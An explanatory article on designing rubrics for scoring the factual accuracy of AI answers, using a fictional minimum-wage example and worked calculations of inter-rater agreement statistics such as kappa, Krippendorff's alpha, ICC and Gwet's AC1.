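# Rubrics for scoring the factual accuracy of AI responses, and how their granularity affects rater agreement

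## What a rubric for factual accuracy consists of

A rubric for factual accuracy is a set of written rules for scoring how accurate an AI system's response is. AI companies use these scores to compare models and to report how often a model states something false, and researchers use them to find out whether a training method reduces errors. The raters who apply the rules can be people or other language models, and the usefulness of the scores depends largely on whether two raters give the same response the same score.

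The word "rubric" comes from education. *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (Popham, ASCD, 1997) traces it to the large red letters (Latin *ruber*) with which monks began each section of a copied book. By 1997, it meant a guide for scoring essays and other work that students compose themselves, with criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for turning these into a score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies nearly the same definition to AI output.

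Popham thought rubrics unnecessary for multiple-choice tests because an answer key is enough to grade them. Some tests of AI factuality are almost as simple to grade. SimpleQA Verified, for example, has 1,000 questions, each with a single indisputable answer. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, the grader only has to mark a response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

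Even an answer key leaves the grader some judgement. If the key has "Lyon" and the response is "France", the grader has to decide whether the response is wrong or just vague. The grading prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) counts an insufficiently specific answer as incorrect, which still leaves open how specific is enough. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, a language model and human raters graded the same responses and agreed on 88.3% of them. The model failed another 10.8% that the human raters passed, and passed 0.9% that they failed. A typical answer that only the model failed was consistent with the official one but underspecified.

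Long answers are harder to score because they can be partly correct, or correct in many different ways, and an answer key doesn't account for either. *MAD-Fact* (2025) points out that people mostly use models for long-form text, while most factuality tests cover short answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which traditional dishes use some ingredient, where two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. An answer about how an everyday object reached its modern form can get every milestone right but put them in the wrong order.

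### An answer about a minimum wage

Suppose someone asks what happened after the city of Port Ansel (which does not exist) raised its minimum wage, and a model replies:

> Port Ansel raised its minimum wage to 16 dollars an hour in 2021. The rise covered 40,000 workers. Restaurant employment grew over the next two years. The rise caused restaurants to close, and it was unfair to small businesses.

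That makes six statements, and a patient checker would find the following.

| Statement | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| (a) The rise came in 2021 | Correct |
| (b) The new rate was 16 dollars | Correct |
| (c) It covered 40,000 workers | Wrong: it covered 25,000 |
| (d) Restaurant employment grew afterwards | True but misleading: it grew 2%, against 6% in the surrounding region |
| (e) The rise caused restaurants to close | The evidence is divided |
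| (f) The rise was unfair to small businesses | A value judgement |

### The parts of the rubric

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) divides rubric design into organising the criteria, making them usable, and combining the scores. For factual accuracy, the rubric designer first has to decide what evidence to use and what unit to score.

To mark (c) wrong, a rater needs a source to check it against, such as the open web, a reference work, or a document supplied with the question. *Thomson* describes a test that supplies documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and requires every statement to be traceable to the document. A true statement from elsewhere would presumably fail. The choice of source changes scores a lot. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which retested published methods for reducing errors, checked the claims in the same model-written biographies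 first against retrieved evidence and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For methods that produce long responses, the switch lowered precision (the share of claims that check out) by about twenty points and changed the methods' ranking.

The scored unit is the stretch of text that gets its own score. It can be the whole response, a sentence, or a claim, which is a single statement that a rater can check on its own. The Port Ansel answer is one response, four sentences and six claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with that model, reports results for two of these units. OpenAI used a language model with web access to check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for minor and major errors, then published the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error. In the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic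 (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 had errors in slightly fewer of its claims than the older GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but major errors in more of its responses (22.0% against 20.6%). Severity may explain part of this, since only the claim figure includes minor errors. But o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and an answer with more claims has more chances to contain a major error.

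A criterion is one thing the rater has to judge, such as whether a stated figure is correct. Most work on long answers has used criteria that check whether each claim in the response holds up. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, GAMUT, instead starts from a description of what a complete answer should contain, backed by human-verified web evidence. It converts that description by fixed rules into a list of narrow checks, because judges score narrow checks more consistently than rich structure. Under such a rubric, (c) lowers the answer's score only if one of the checks concerns the number of workers, and (f) probably matches no check.

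Levels are the ordered scores available on a criterion, and a descriptor is the written requirement for earning a level. A criterion needs at least two levels, met and unmet. GAMUT's checks are nominally pass-or-fail, but the judge picks among four verdicts (meets, partially meets, missing, contradicts) to distinguish leaving a fact out from getting it wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch add a "cannot assess" verdict for when the rater lacks the information to decide. Statement (d) is hard to score on any of these scales, and professional fact-checkers' scales often have a separate rating for statements that are accurate but misleading.

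Last comes the rule that combines the scores. GAMUT's, with $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ for the number of checks that the response meets, partially meets, misses and contradicts, is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}.$$

Suppose the Port Ansel rubric has four equally important checks, on the year, the rate, the number of workers and how restaurant employment compared with the region. The answer meets the first two, contradicts the third and, if the judge is generous about (d), partially meets the fourth. It scores $(2 + 0.5 - 2)/(2 + 1 + 0 + 2) = 0.1$. If it had left out the number of workers, it would have scored $2.5/4$, or about 0.63. Chen and colleagues intend this gap because they want a cautious answer to outrank a confidently wrong one. A rule that gave zero for both omission and error would give both answers about 0.63. The full benchmark also sorts checks into three tiers of importance,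 weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A rubric needs a rule for "cannot assess" verdicts as well. When a rater accepts (a), (b) and (d), rejects (c) and cannot assess (e), the answer scores three out of four if the rubric skips such verdicts and three out of five if it counts them as zero.

A published accuracy figure is hard to interpret without these parts. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate on its web page changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI attributed changes of this size to the exact version of the model and the evaluation run. That may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it with. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

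### Why two careful raters differ

The raters may be people or a judge model, which is a language model that applies the rubric. They give one overall score if the rubric is holistic, or score several criteria separately if it is analytic, even if those scores are later added up.

Suppose two people score the Port Ansel answer on a holistic five-level scale, where 5 means wholly accurate, 4 mostly accurate, 3 an even mix, 2 mostly inaccurate, and 1 wholly inaccurate. Both look up every claim, and their findings match the table above exactly.

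Rater A accepts (a) and (b), rejects (c), and accepts (d) because employment did grow. She excludes (e) because the studies conflict and it isn't her job to resolve the disagreement, and (f) because it is an opinion. Three of the four statements she counts are right, so she gives a 4.

Rater B also accepts (a) and (b) and rejects (c). He rejects (d) because it would lead a reader to think that restaurants did well, (e) because the model stated a disputed cause as settled, and (f) because it presented an opinion as a finding. He counts two of the six as right and gives a 2.

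The two raters agree on the facts about Port Ansel but disagree about whether a misleading truth is an error, how to treat contested evidence, and whether value judgements are in scope. The scale doesn't cover any of these questions. A third rater who sided with B on all three, but thought the date and the rate were the most important parts of the answer, could defend a 3. Mueller, in a guide to classroom rubrics, points out that a single holistic level gets harder to choose the more a piece of work varies across criteria, and the six statements in this answer vary widely.

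In practice, raters usually disagree by small amounts. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, three people scored the correctness of 43 responses on a scale from 0 to 2. They often disagreed over whether a response deserved a 1 or a 2. One rater was a little stricter throughout, averaging 1.14, while the other two averaged 1.28 and 1.30.

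### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same item match. Reliability is how much of the variation in scores comes from the items rather than from the raters or chance. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) complain in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that people use the words interchangeably. But one can be high when the other is close to zero.

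Take four answers that A scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 while B, one level stricter, scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never agree. Yet the eight scores have a variance of 1.5, of which 1.25 comes from differences between the answers, so five-sixths of the variation is about the thing being measured. Now take a hundred answers from a very good model. Each rater gives a 5 to all but one, and they pick a different one. They agree on 98 out of 100, and the scores are useless for telling a better answer from a worse one. (Statistics such as Cohen's kappa exist partly to deal with cases like this.)

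Validity is separate from rater agreement. The American professional standards for testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. For a factual accuracy rubric, the interpretation is that a higher score means a more accurate answer. If a rubric told raters to accept any claim with a citation attached, they would almost always agree, but the scores would measure whether claims had citations rather than whether they were accurate.

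OpenAI had people check the claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader's verdict on only 75% of them. After reviewing the mismatches, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This conclusion calls for some caution because OpenAI was assessing its own grader, but if it is right, closer agreement with those people would have made the grader worse. Judge models can also disagree with each other. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used a different judge model to regrade responses to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and up to a third of the labels changed.

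### Three meanings of granularity

People often propose making a rubric more or less granular to improve agreement between raters. Granularity can mean at least three things: the number of scoring levels, the size of the unit being scored, and the detail of the wording. A rubric can be fine-grained in one sense and coarse in the others, and there is no reason to expect all three to affect agreement in the same way.

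More levels give raters more ways to disagree. Brown University's teaching guide *Why Use Rubrics?* reports research in which graders became less consistent as the number of quality levels rose. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales, including 0–100, and found that scores from people and language models agreed most closely on 0–5. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge model matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with graded levels, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The graded criteria covered qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the levels and how much to such qualities being harder to define than truth.

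Popham argued that raters are more likely to agree when the scoring rules are more detailed and constraining. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and added context brought judge models' scores closer to those of human raters, while greater complexity tended to reduce agreement. So detail helps until the rater has too much to keep in mind at once. They studied student essays and instruction-following, and the results might differ for factual accuracy.

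The size of the scored unit is the least clear of the three, partly because people rarely change it alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "granularity" for a progression from holistic through analytic to "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. Replacing an overall score from 1 to 5 with a checklist of that kind both shrinks the scored unit and cuts the number of levels from five to two, so if agreement then rises, either change could be responsible.

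A ten-level scale would not resolve A and B's disagreement about (d). Scoring claim by claim would at least show that they already agree on (a), (b) and (c), and that the whole gap between their scores of 4 and 2 comes from the other three. The rubric could settle (d) with one more sentence saying whether a literally true statement counts as an error if it leaves a false impression.

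## Measuring agreement between raters

When a designer adds a rule about true but misleading statements, the measured change in rater agreement depends a good deal on the statistic used. Two common statistics can give values of −0.02 and 0.94 for the same set of ratings.

One invented example is enough to work through most of them. Two raters score the same 100 answers as inaccurate, partly accurate or accurate.

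| | Rater 2: inaccurate | Rater 2: partly accurate | Rater 2: accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: inaccurate | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Rater 1: partly accurate | 4 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Rater 1: accurate | 0 | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters disagreed on 32 answers, by one level each time. In 24 of these, one rater chose "partly accurate" and the other chose "accurate".

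### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that both raters put at the same level, here $P_o = (16 + 14 + 38)/100 = 0.68$. It is easy to understand, but some of those matches would occur even if the two sets of ratings had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. Both raters call 20% of the answers inaccurate, 30% partly accurate and 50% accurate, so $P_e = 0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.38$ and $\kappa = 0.30/0.62 = 0.48$. The raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

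The correction for chance can be large. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, a judge model matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time but had a kappa of 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Plain kappa counts a near miss as a total disagreement. That makes little sense for ordered levels, and *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a handbook chapter, warns that kappa can "dramatically understate" agreement on them. Weighted kappa gives partial credit instead. For two ratings $i$ levels apart on a scale with $k$ levels, MedCalc's *Inter-rater agreement*, a guide to a statistics calculator, gives the two usual sets of weights:

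$$w_i = 1 - \frac{i}{k-1} \;\text{(linear)}, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{i^2}{(k-1)^2} \;\text{(quadratic)}.$$

With three levels, the quadratic weights are 1 for a match, 0.75 for adjacent levels and 0 for opposite ends. The formula for kappa stays the same, but $P_o$ and $P_e$ now include the partial credit. In the example, $P_o$ rises to $0.68 + 0.75 \times 0.32 = 0.92$ and $P_e$ to 0.695, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.74. Linear weights give 0.61.

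Weighted and unweighted kappas can't be ranked against each other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, naturalness had the highest kappa of any criterion, 0.72, even though the judge model picked the exact level at most 58% of the time. That kappa was quadratic weighted, while the 0.64 for factual accuracy was unweighted, and they caution against comparing the two.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

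$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two levels. If any mismatch counts as 1, in the example $D_o = 0.32$, $D_e = 0.623$ and alpha is 0.49. If the distance is the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, alpha is 0.74. A reported alpha is therefore not fully defined unless the paper also gives the distance function.

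Alpha is attractive because it is flexible. It can handle any number of raters, ordered or unordered levels, and missing ratings, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research. It also works when the raters are repeated runs of one judge model, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) used it this way to measure how far judge models agreed with themselves over three runs.

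Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even with two raters, unordered levels and no missing ratings, although James writes that they are equal in that case. Kappa uses each rater's own totals to calculate chance agreement, while alpha pools them. Suppose two raters both accept 70 of 100 claims, both reject 10, and disagree on 20. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.38. If rater 1 rejects the claim in all 20, kappa rises to 0.41, because raters with different totals would agree less often by chance. Alpha is 0.38 in both cases. This is a drawback of kappa for a rubric meant to make raters equally strict, since kappa can be slightly higher when they are not.

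### The ICC, for one rater and for a panel

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) treats scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the items. It is thus a measure of reliability in the strict sense. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* gives formulas for $n$ items that $k$ raters have all scored:

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{V_{\text{items}} - V_{\text{rest}}}{V_{\text{items}} + (k-1)\,V_{\text{rest}} + k\,(V_{\text{raters}} - V_{\text{rest}})/n},$$

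$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{V_{\text{items}} - V_{\text{rest}}}{V_{\text{items}} + (V_{\text{raters}} - V_{\text{rest}})/n}.$$

The three $V$ terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. $V_{\text{items}}$ reflects how much the items' average scores differ, $V_{\text{raters}}$ how much the raters' average scores differ, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ the remaining variation. The first formula estimates the reliability of one rater's score, and the second estimates the reliability of the average score from all $k$ raters.

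Scoring the example's three levels as 1, 2 and 3 gives $V_{\text{items}} = 1.07$ and $V_{\text{rest}} = 0.16$. $V_{\text{raters}}$ is zero because both raters average 2.3. The ICC is 0.74 for one rater and 0.85 for the mean of the two. The single-rater ICC matches quadratic weighted kappa. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) note in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* that the two measures are equivalent under certain conditions.

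Both formulas measure absolute agreement. Raters A and B in the previous section scored four answers and were always one level apart. Their correlation is 1, but the single-rater ICC is 0.77 because it counts the difference in strictness as error. This is slightly below the five-sixths calculated in that section because the ICC treats the raters and answers as samples from larger groups. Other versions of the ICC measure only consistency and would give 1. Consistency is enough if the same raters score every model and only the ranking matters. A company that wants to publish "average accuracy 4.1 out of 5" needs absolute agreement.

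The reliability of a panel follows from the reliability of one rater by the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of a single rater and $r_k$ is that of the mean of $k$ raters. In the example, averaging raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The gain is much larger when individual raters are less reliable. With $r_1 = 0.10$, a single score is almost all noise, but the mean of ten raters has a reliability of about 0.53. Reaching 0.80 would take 36 such raters, compared with four if $r_1 = 0.50$.

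High agreement between panel averages is therefore weak evidence of how well one rater can apply the rubric. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* averaged the scores of twelve people and, separately, of six models, then measured how well the two averages agreed. Someone who plans to use one judge model needs the agreement figure for that model alone, which the study also computed, though still against the average of the twelve people.

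The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. Ten runs of one judge model share the model's systematic errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five runs of the same model, exact agreement with the reference labels rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the change is noise, but the results show no sign of the large gain that independent raters would bring.

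### Macro F1 and the choice of reference

Many tests of judge models treat the human labels as correct and report F1, a measure from machine learning. For a given level, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that level that the human label confirms. Recall is the share of the human uses that the judge also finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{items that both put at the level}}{\text{judge's total for the level} + \text{human total for the level}}.$$

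Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. If rater 1 is a person and rater 2 is a judge model, the F1 scores in the example are 0.80 for "inaccurate", 0.47 for "partly accurate" and 0.76 for "accurate", and macro F1 is 0.68. The separate scores are more useful than the average because they show that the two raters agree least on "partly accurate".

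F1 does not correct for chance agreement. A judge that labelled every answer accurate would get a macro F1 of 0.22 on these 100 answers. On a two-level scale with 80 accurate answers out of 100, the same judge would get a macro F1 of 0.44, or an F1 of 0.89 if the paper reported only the "accurate" level. Its kappa would be zero on both scales.

A second difficulty arises when a paper uses one statistic for agreement among people and another for the judge's agreement with them. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), three authors rated 100 model outputs with an alpha of 0.76, and the judge model matched human labels with 81% accuracy and an F1 of 80%. These numbers are respectable, but they don't show whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) allows a closer comparison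 because it computed weighted kappa both for every pair of experts and for the judge model against the experts' median rating. This comparison still favours the judge somewhat, since a median is steadier than any one expert's rating.

Measured agreement can depend more on the choice of human reference than on the choice of statistic. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Matching at least one expert becomes easier as the experts disagree more with each other.

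### When nearly every answer is accurate

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if one level dominates. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as a paradox, and *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example. Two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. Both say yes for 118 and they disagree on the other seven, so their agreement is 94.4%. But they say yes so often that chance agreement is 94.5%, which makes kappa −0.02.

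Gwet uses a simple model to explain the problem. It has two raters, each of whom is equally accurate whether or not the trait is present. In fact-checking, two raters who each judge 95% of claims correctly would agree on 90.5% of them, whatever the mix of true and false claims. For these raters, the model gives the following results.

| Share of claims that are inaccurate | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
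|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Because models make fewer factual errors as they improve, a team that tests its rubric on a weak model and then on a strong one may see kappa fall sharply, even though the raters are as careful as before.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard kappa as biased in such conditions. But if the ratings are meant to find inaccurate claims, the low kappa of 0.14 is a fair warning. The raters in the bottom row are as skilled as those in the rows above, but their flags are much less informative. Each rater flags 5.9% of the claims as inaccurate, and only about one flag in six is right, because accurate claims flagged by mistake far outnumber the real errors.

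AC1, Gwet's alternative, has the same form as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For $q$ levels, with $\pi_k$ the share of all ratings at level $k$,

$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

Gwet reasons that, with two levels, raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and that a guess produces a match half the time. Gwet estimates how often raters guess from how evenly the ratings spread over the two levels, assuming that people who guess would use both about equally. If nearly all ratings fall on one level, the estimated rate of guessing is very low, so the formula subtracts almost nothing. AC1 is 0.94 for the 125 people. For the 100 answers, whose ratings are spread more evenly, it is 0.54, fairly close to kappa.

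The weak point is the inference from lopsided ratings to little guessing. Two raters who accept every claim without reading it will produce the most lopsided ratings possible, and their AC1 is a perfect 1. (Kappa is undefined for them, zero divided by zero, which is arguably the better answer.)

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to score long reports written by DualGraph, an AI research system they built. To check the judge, they showed five people its scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and asked them to rate each one reasonable or unreasonable. Of the 1,270 ratings, 1,238 were "reasonable", and all five raters chose "reasonable" on 225 criteria. Agreement among the raters, measured by AC1, was 0.95.

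Only 32 judgements were "unreasonable", and they fell on 29 different criteria. At least 26 of those criteria must therefore have had a single objector, so the annotators almost never objected to the same thing. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, would be between 0.02 and 0.07 on these counts. Shi and colleagues did nothing wrong in reporting AC1, and they named it and gave the counts needed for this calculation. The data show that objections were rare, but a reader who saw only "inter-annotator agreement: 0.95" would probably think that five people had independently picked out the same good and bad judgements.

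Judge models show the same pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the treatment advice in medical answers. For one label, the models marked nearly every answer "no" and percent agreement was high, but the low kappas showed that they disagreed on which answers deserved a "yes". Kappa averaged 0.12 across all labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) handles the problem by reporting alpha, pairwise kappa and percent agreement together. Including the table of counts would be better still, since readers can compute any of these statistics from it.

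Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Many papers use a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch made the scale for kappa and, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial") on the same cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1.

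Small samples make the labels even less reliable. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.48 runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, or from "fair" to "substantial". Cicchetti and Fleiss's *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels. That is a minimum for using the statistic and doesn't guarantee a narrow interval. A rubric change that raises kappa from 0.48 to 0.55 on 100 answers could easily be due to chance.

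### What merging levels does to the figures

After the rating is finished, researchers sometimes collapse the scale by merging adjacent levels. In the example, they could merge "partly accurate" with either neighbouring level, using the same 200 ratings.

| Statistic | Three levels | "Partly" merged into "inaccurate" | "Partly" merged into "accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 68% | 76% | 92% |
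| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (any mismatch counts as 1) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| ICC, one rater | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ICC, mean of two raters | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Percent agreement can't fall when levels are merged, because every match remains a match and some mismatches become matches. At least part of any gain from merging is therefore arithmetic, and how much depends on which levels are merged. Merging "partly accurate" into "accurate" removes the 24 disagreements between those two levels and leaves eight, whereas merging it into "inaccurate" removes only those eight.

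The two cuts also require different judgements. When "partly" counts as inaccurate, raters have to decide whether an answer is fully accurate, and they are not very good at it. When "partly" counts as accurate, they only have to recognise answers that have little or nothing right. A developer who picks the second cut for its 92% is choosing the easier judgement, which may not be the one users care about.

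Whether merging levels raises or lowers measured agreement depends on the statistic. Merging the middle level into "inaccurate" raises plain kappa slightly but cuts quadratic weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.52. With three levels, weighted kappa gives three-quarters credit when raters differ by one level. With two levels it gives no partial credit, so the 24 remaining disagreements count in full. These results don't show whether raters would find a two-level scale easier to use, which would require them to rate the answers again on two levels.

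Brenner and Kliebsch showed that quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions, while linear weighted kappa is less sensitive. For example, if two raters' impressions of accuracy follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, and both raters sort the answers into a better and a worse half, they agree on about 80% of answers and kappa is 0.59. As the number of evenly spaced levels increases, quadratic weighted kappa climbs towards 0.8 because the scores capture more of the raters' impressions, but percent agreement falls towards zero because exact matches become rare. A comparison of a two-level rubric with a ten-level one could therefore favour either, depending on the statistic, even if the raters' impressions were equally close in both cases.

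## Deciding what counts as an error

Reducing the number of levels doesn't help when raters disagree about what an error is. Rao and Callison-Burch had this problem with their yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy. To check how stable their reference labels were, they collected a second set for 50 of their 100 chatbot conversations, made from the written guidelines without looking at the first set. Kappa between the two sets was 0.62 for factual accuracy. The mismatches were typically borderline cases where an omission was counted as a factual gap in one set but not in the other.

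If both sets of labels called 72% of responses accurate, as the labels for the full test set do, a kappa of 0.62 corresponds to about 42 matches and eight mismatches. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs very roughly from 0.37 to 0.87. The kappa also doesn't measure agreement between two people, because a language model wrote the conversations and the first labels came with them. There were only two levels, so merging levels could not have removed the mismatches, but adding a sentence about omissions might have.

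The judge model's kappa against the first set of labels was 0.64, about the same as the kappa between the two sets of labels. A judge that scored much higher might only have learned how omissions were treated in the first set. The judge passed 11 of the 28 responses labelled inaccurate and failed 2 of the 72 labelled accurate. Either it missed real errors or it applied a narrower definition of error than the labels did, and we can't determine which from the counts.

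### False, unsupported and outdated statements

Even when a statement is plainly false, a rubric's designers must decide whether a small mistake counts as an error. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They rated an answer as having "some issues" with accuracy if its mistakes would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" if they could. They found significant inaccuracies in 17% of answers and minor ones in another 31%, so the error rate is 17% or 48%, depending on whether minor mistakes count.

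To apply the word "materially", a rater has to predict how a reader will use the answer. For example, one Gemini answer described a new UK law as making it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. The EBU lists this among the potentially consequential errors, but a rater might call it minor, reasoning that shoppers won't find the product either way. Numbers raise a similar problem, and Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately included borderline cases of reasonable rounding. A rubric can settle these cases by stating a tolerance, but a tolerance is harder to write for legal descriptions.

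A statement is unsupported if the cited or supplied evidence doesn't back it up, whether or not it is true. Counting such statements as errors makes the score measure faithfulness to the evidence, which can differ from truth. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of errors, gives an example in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members, accurately citing a 2023 news story. By the time Copilot answered, Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members. A rater who checked only the cited source would pass the answer, even though it was wrong. The reverse happens when a true statement comes with an irrelevant link.

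The toolkit counts both factual errors and misreporting of a cited source as inaccuracy. It puts missing and irrelevant sources under a separate heading, sourcing. This division seems sensible for news, where readers need to check claims for themselves. If a model answers from memory and cites nothing, a sourcing criterion would fail every answer, so it couldn't be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

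The NATO answer was also out of date, and a rubric that counts outdated statements as errors has to specify the date by which answers are judged. The EBU marked each answer with the day the assistant produced it, and told the journalists to judge the facts as of that day. Without this rule, an answer that was correct in June could fail in August because the facts had changed. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. That is an error for a search assistant, but a researcher who wanted to know what a model had learned in training might judge the answer by the date on which the training data ended, and accept it. Copilot's answer would fail under either rule because it named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

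### Misleading, incomplete and unverifiable answers

Rubrics differ more over statements that are true but misleading. Rao and Callison-Burch list "misleading framing", in which individually true statements support a false conclusion, as one of six kinds of factual failure. The EBU study scored context separately, based on whether a non-expert would get a complete answer that didn't mislead. Statement (d) in the Port Ansel answer, about the growth in restaurant employment, would probably fail on factual accuracy under Rao and Callison-Burch's approach, but under the EBU's it would pass on accuracy and lose marks for context.

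Even the EBU's boundary is unclear. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot combined the public reaction with his resignation as a presidential adviser in a way that implied one had led to the other. The toolkit classifies this as an accuracy error, specifically a misrepresented cause.

If the rubric ignores misleading truths, a model can get full marks for a one-sided selection of facts. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can be right on the facts and still subtly legitimise conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement. If the rubric does count misleading truths, raters have to guess what a reader will infer, and their guesses will differ. A rubric could limit this disagreement by counting a true statement as an error only if the rater can write down the specific false conclusion it invites.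 For (d), that conclusion would be "restaurants did well compared with those nearby".

Omissions are harder to limit, because every answer leaves something out. A rubric that penalises them needs a standard of completeness, such as GAMUT's list of what a full answer should contain. Without one, each rater decides what should have been included, which is probably what happened in Rao and Callison-Burch's second set of labels. But if a rubric ignores omissions, a model that replied only "Port Ansel raised its minimum wage in 2021" would score 100% for accuracy, higher than a detailed answer with one wrong figure.

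A claim is unverifiable if the rater finds no good evidence either way. This does not show that the claim is false, though raters may be tempted to treat it that way. Perplexity made that mistake in the EBU study when it found nothing about the Musk salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. Scoring unverifiable claims as errors penalises answers on obscure subjects and makes the score depend on how long the rater searches.

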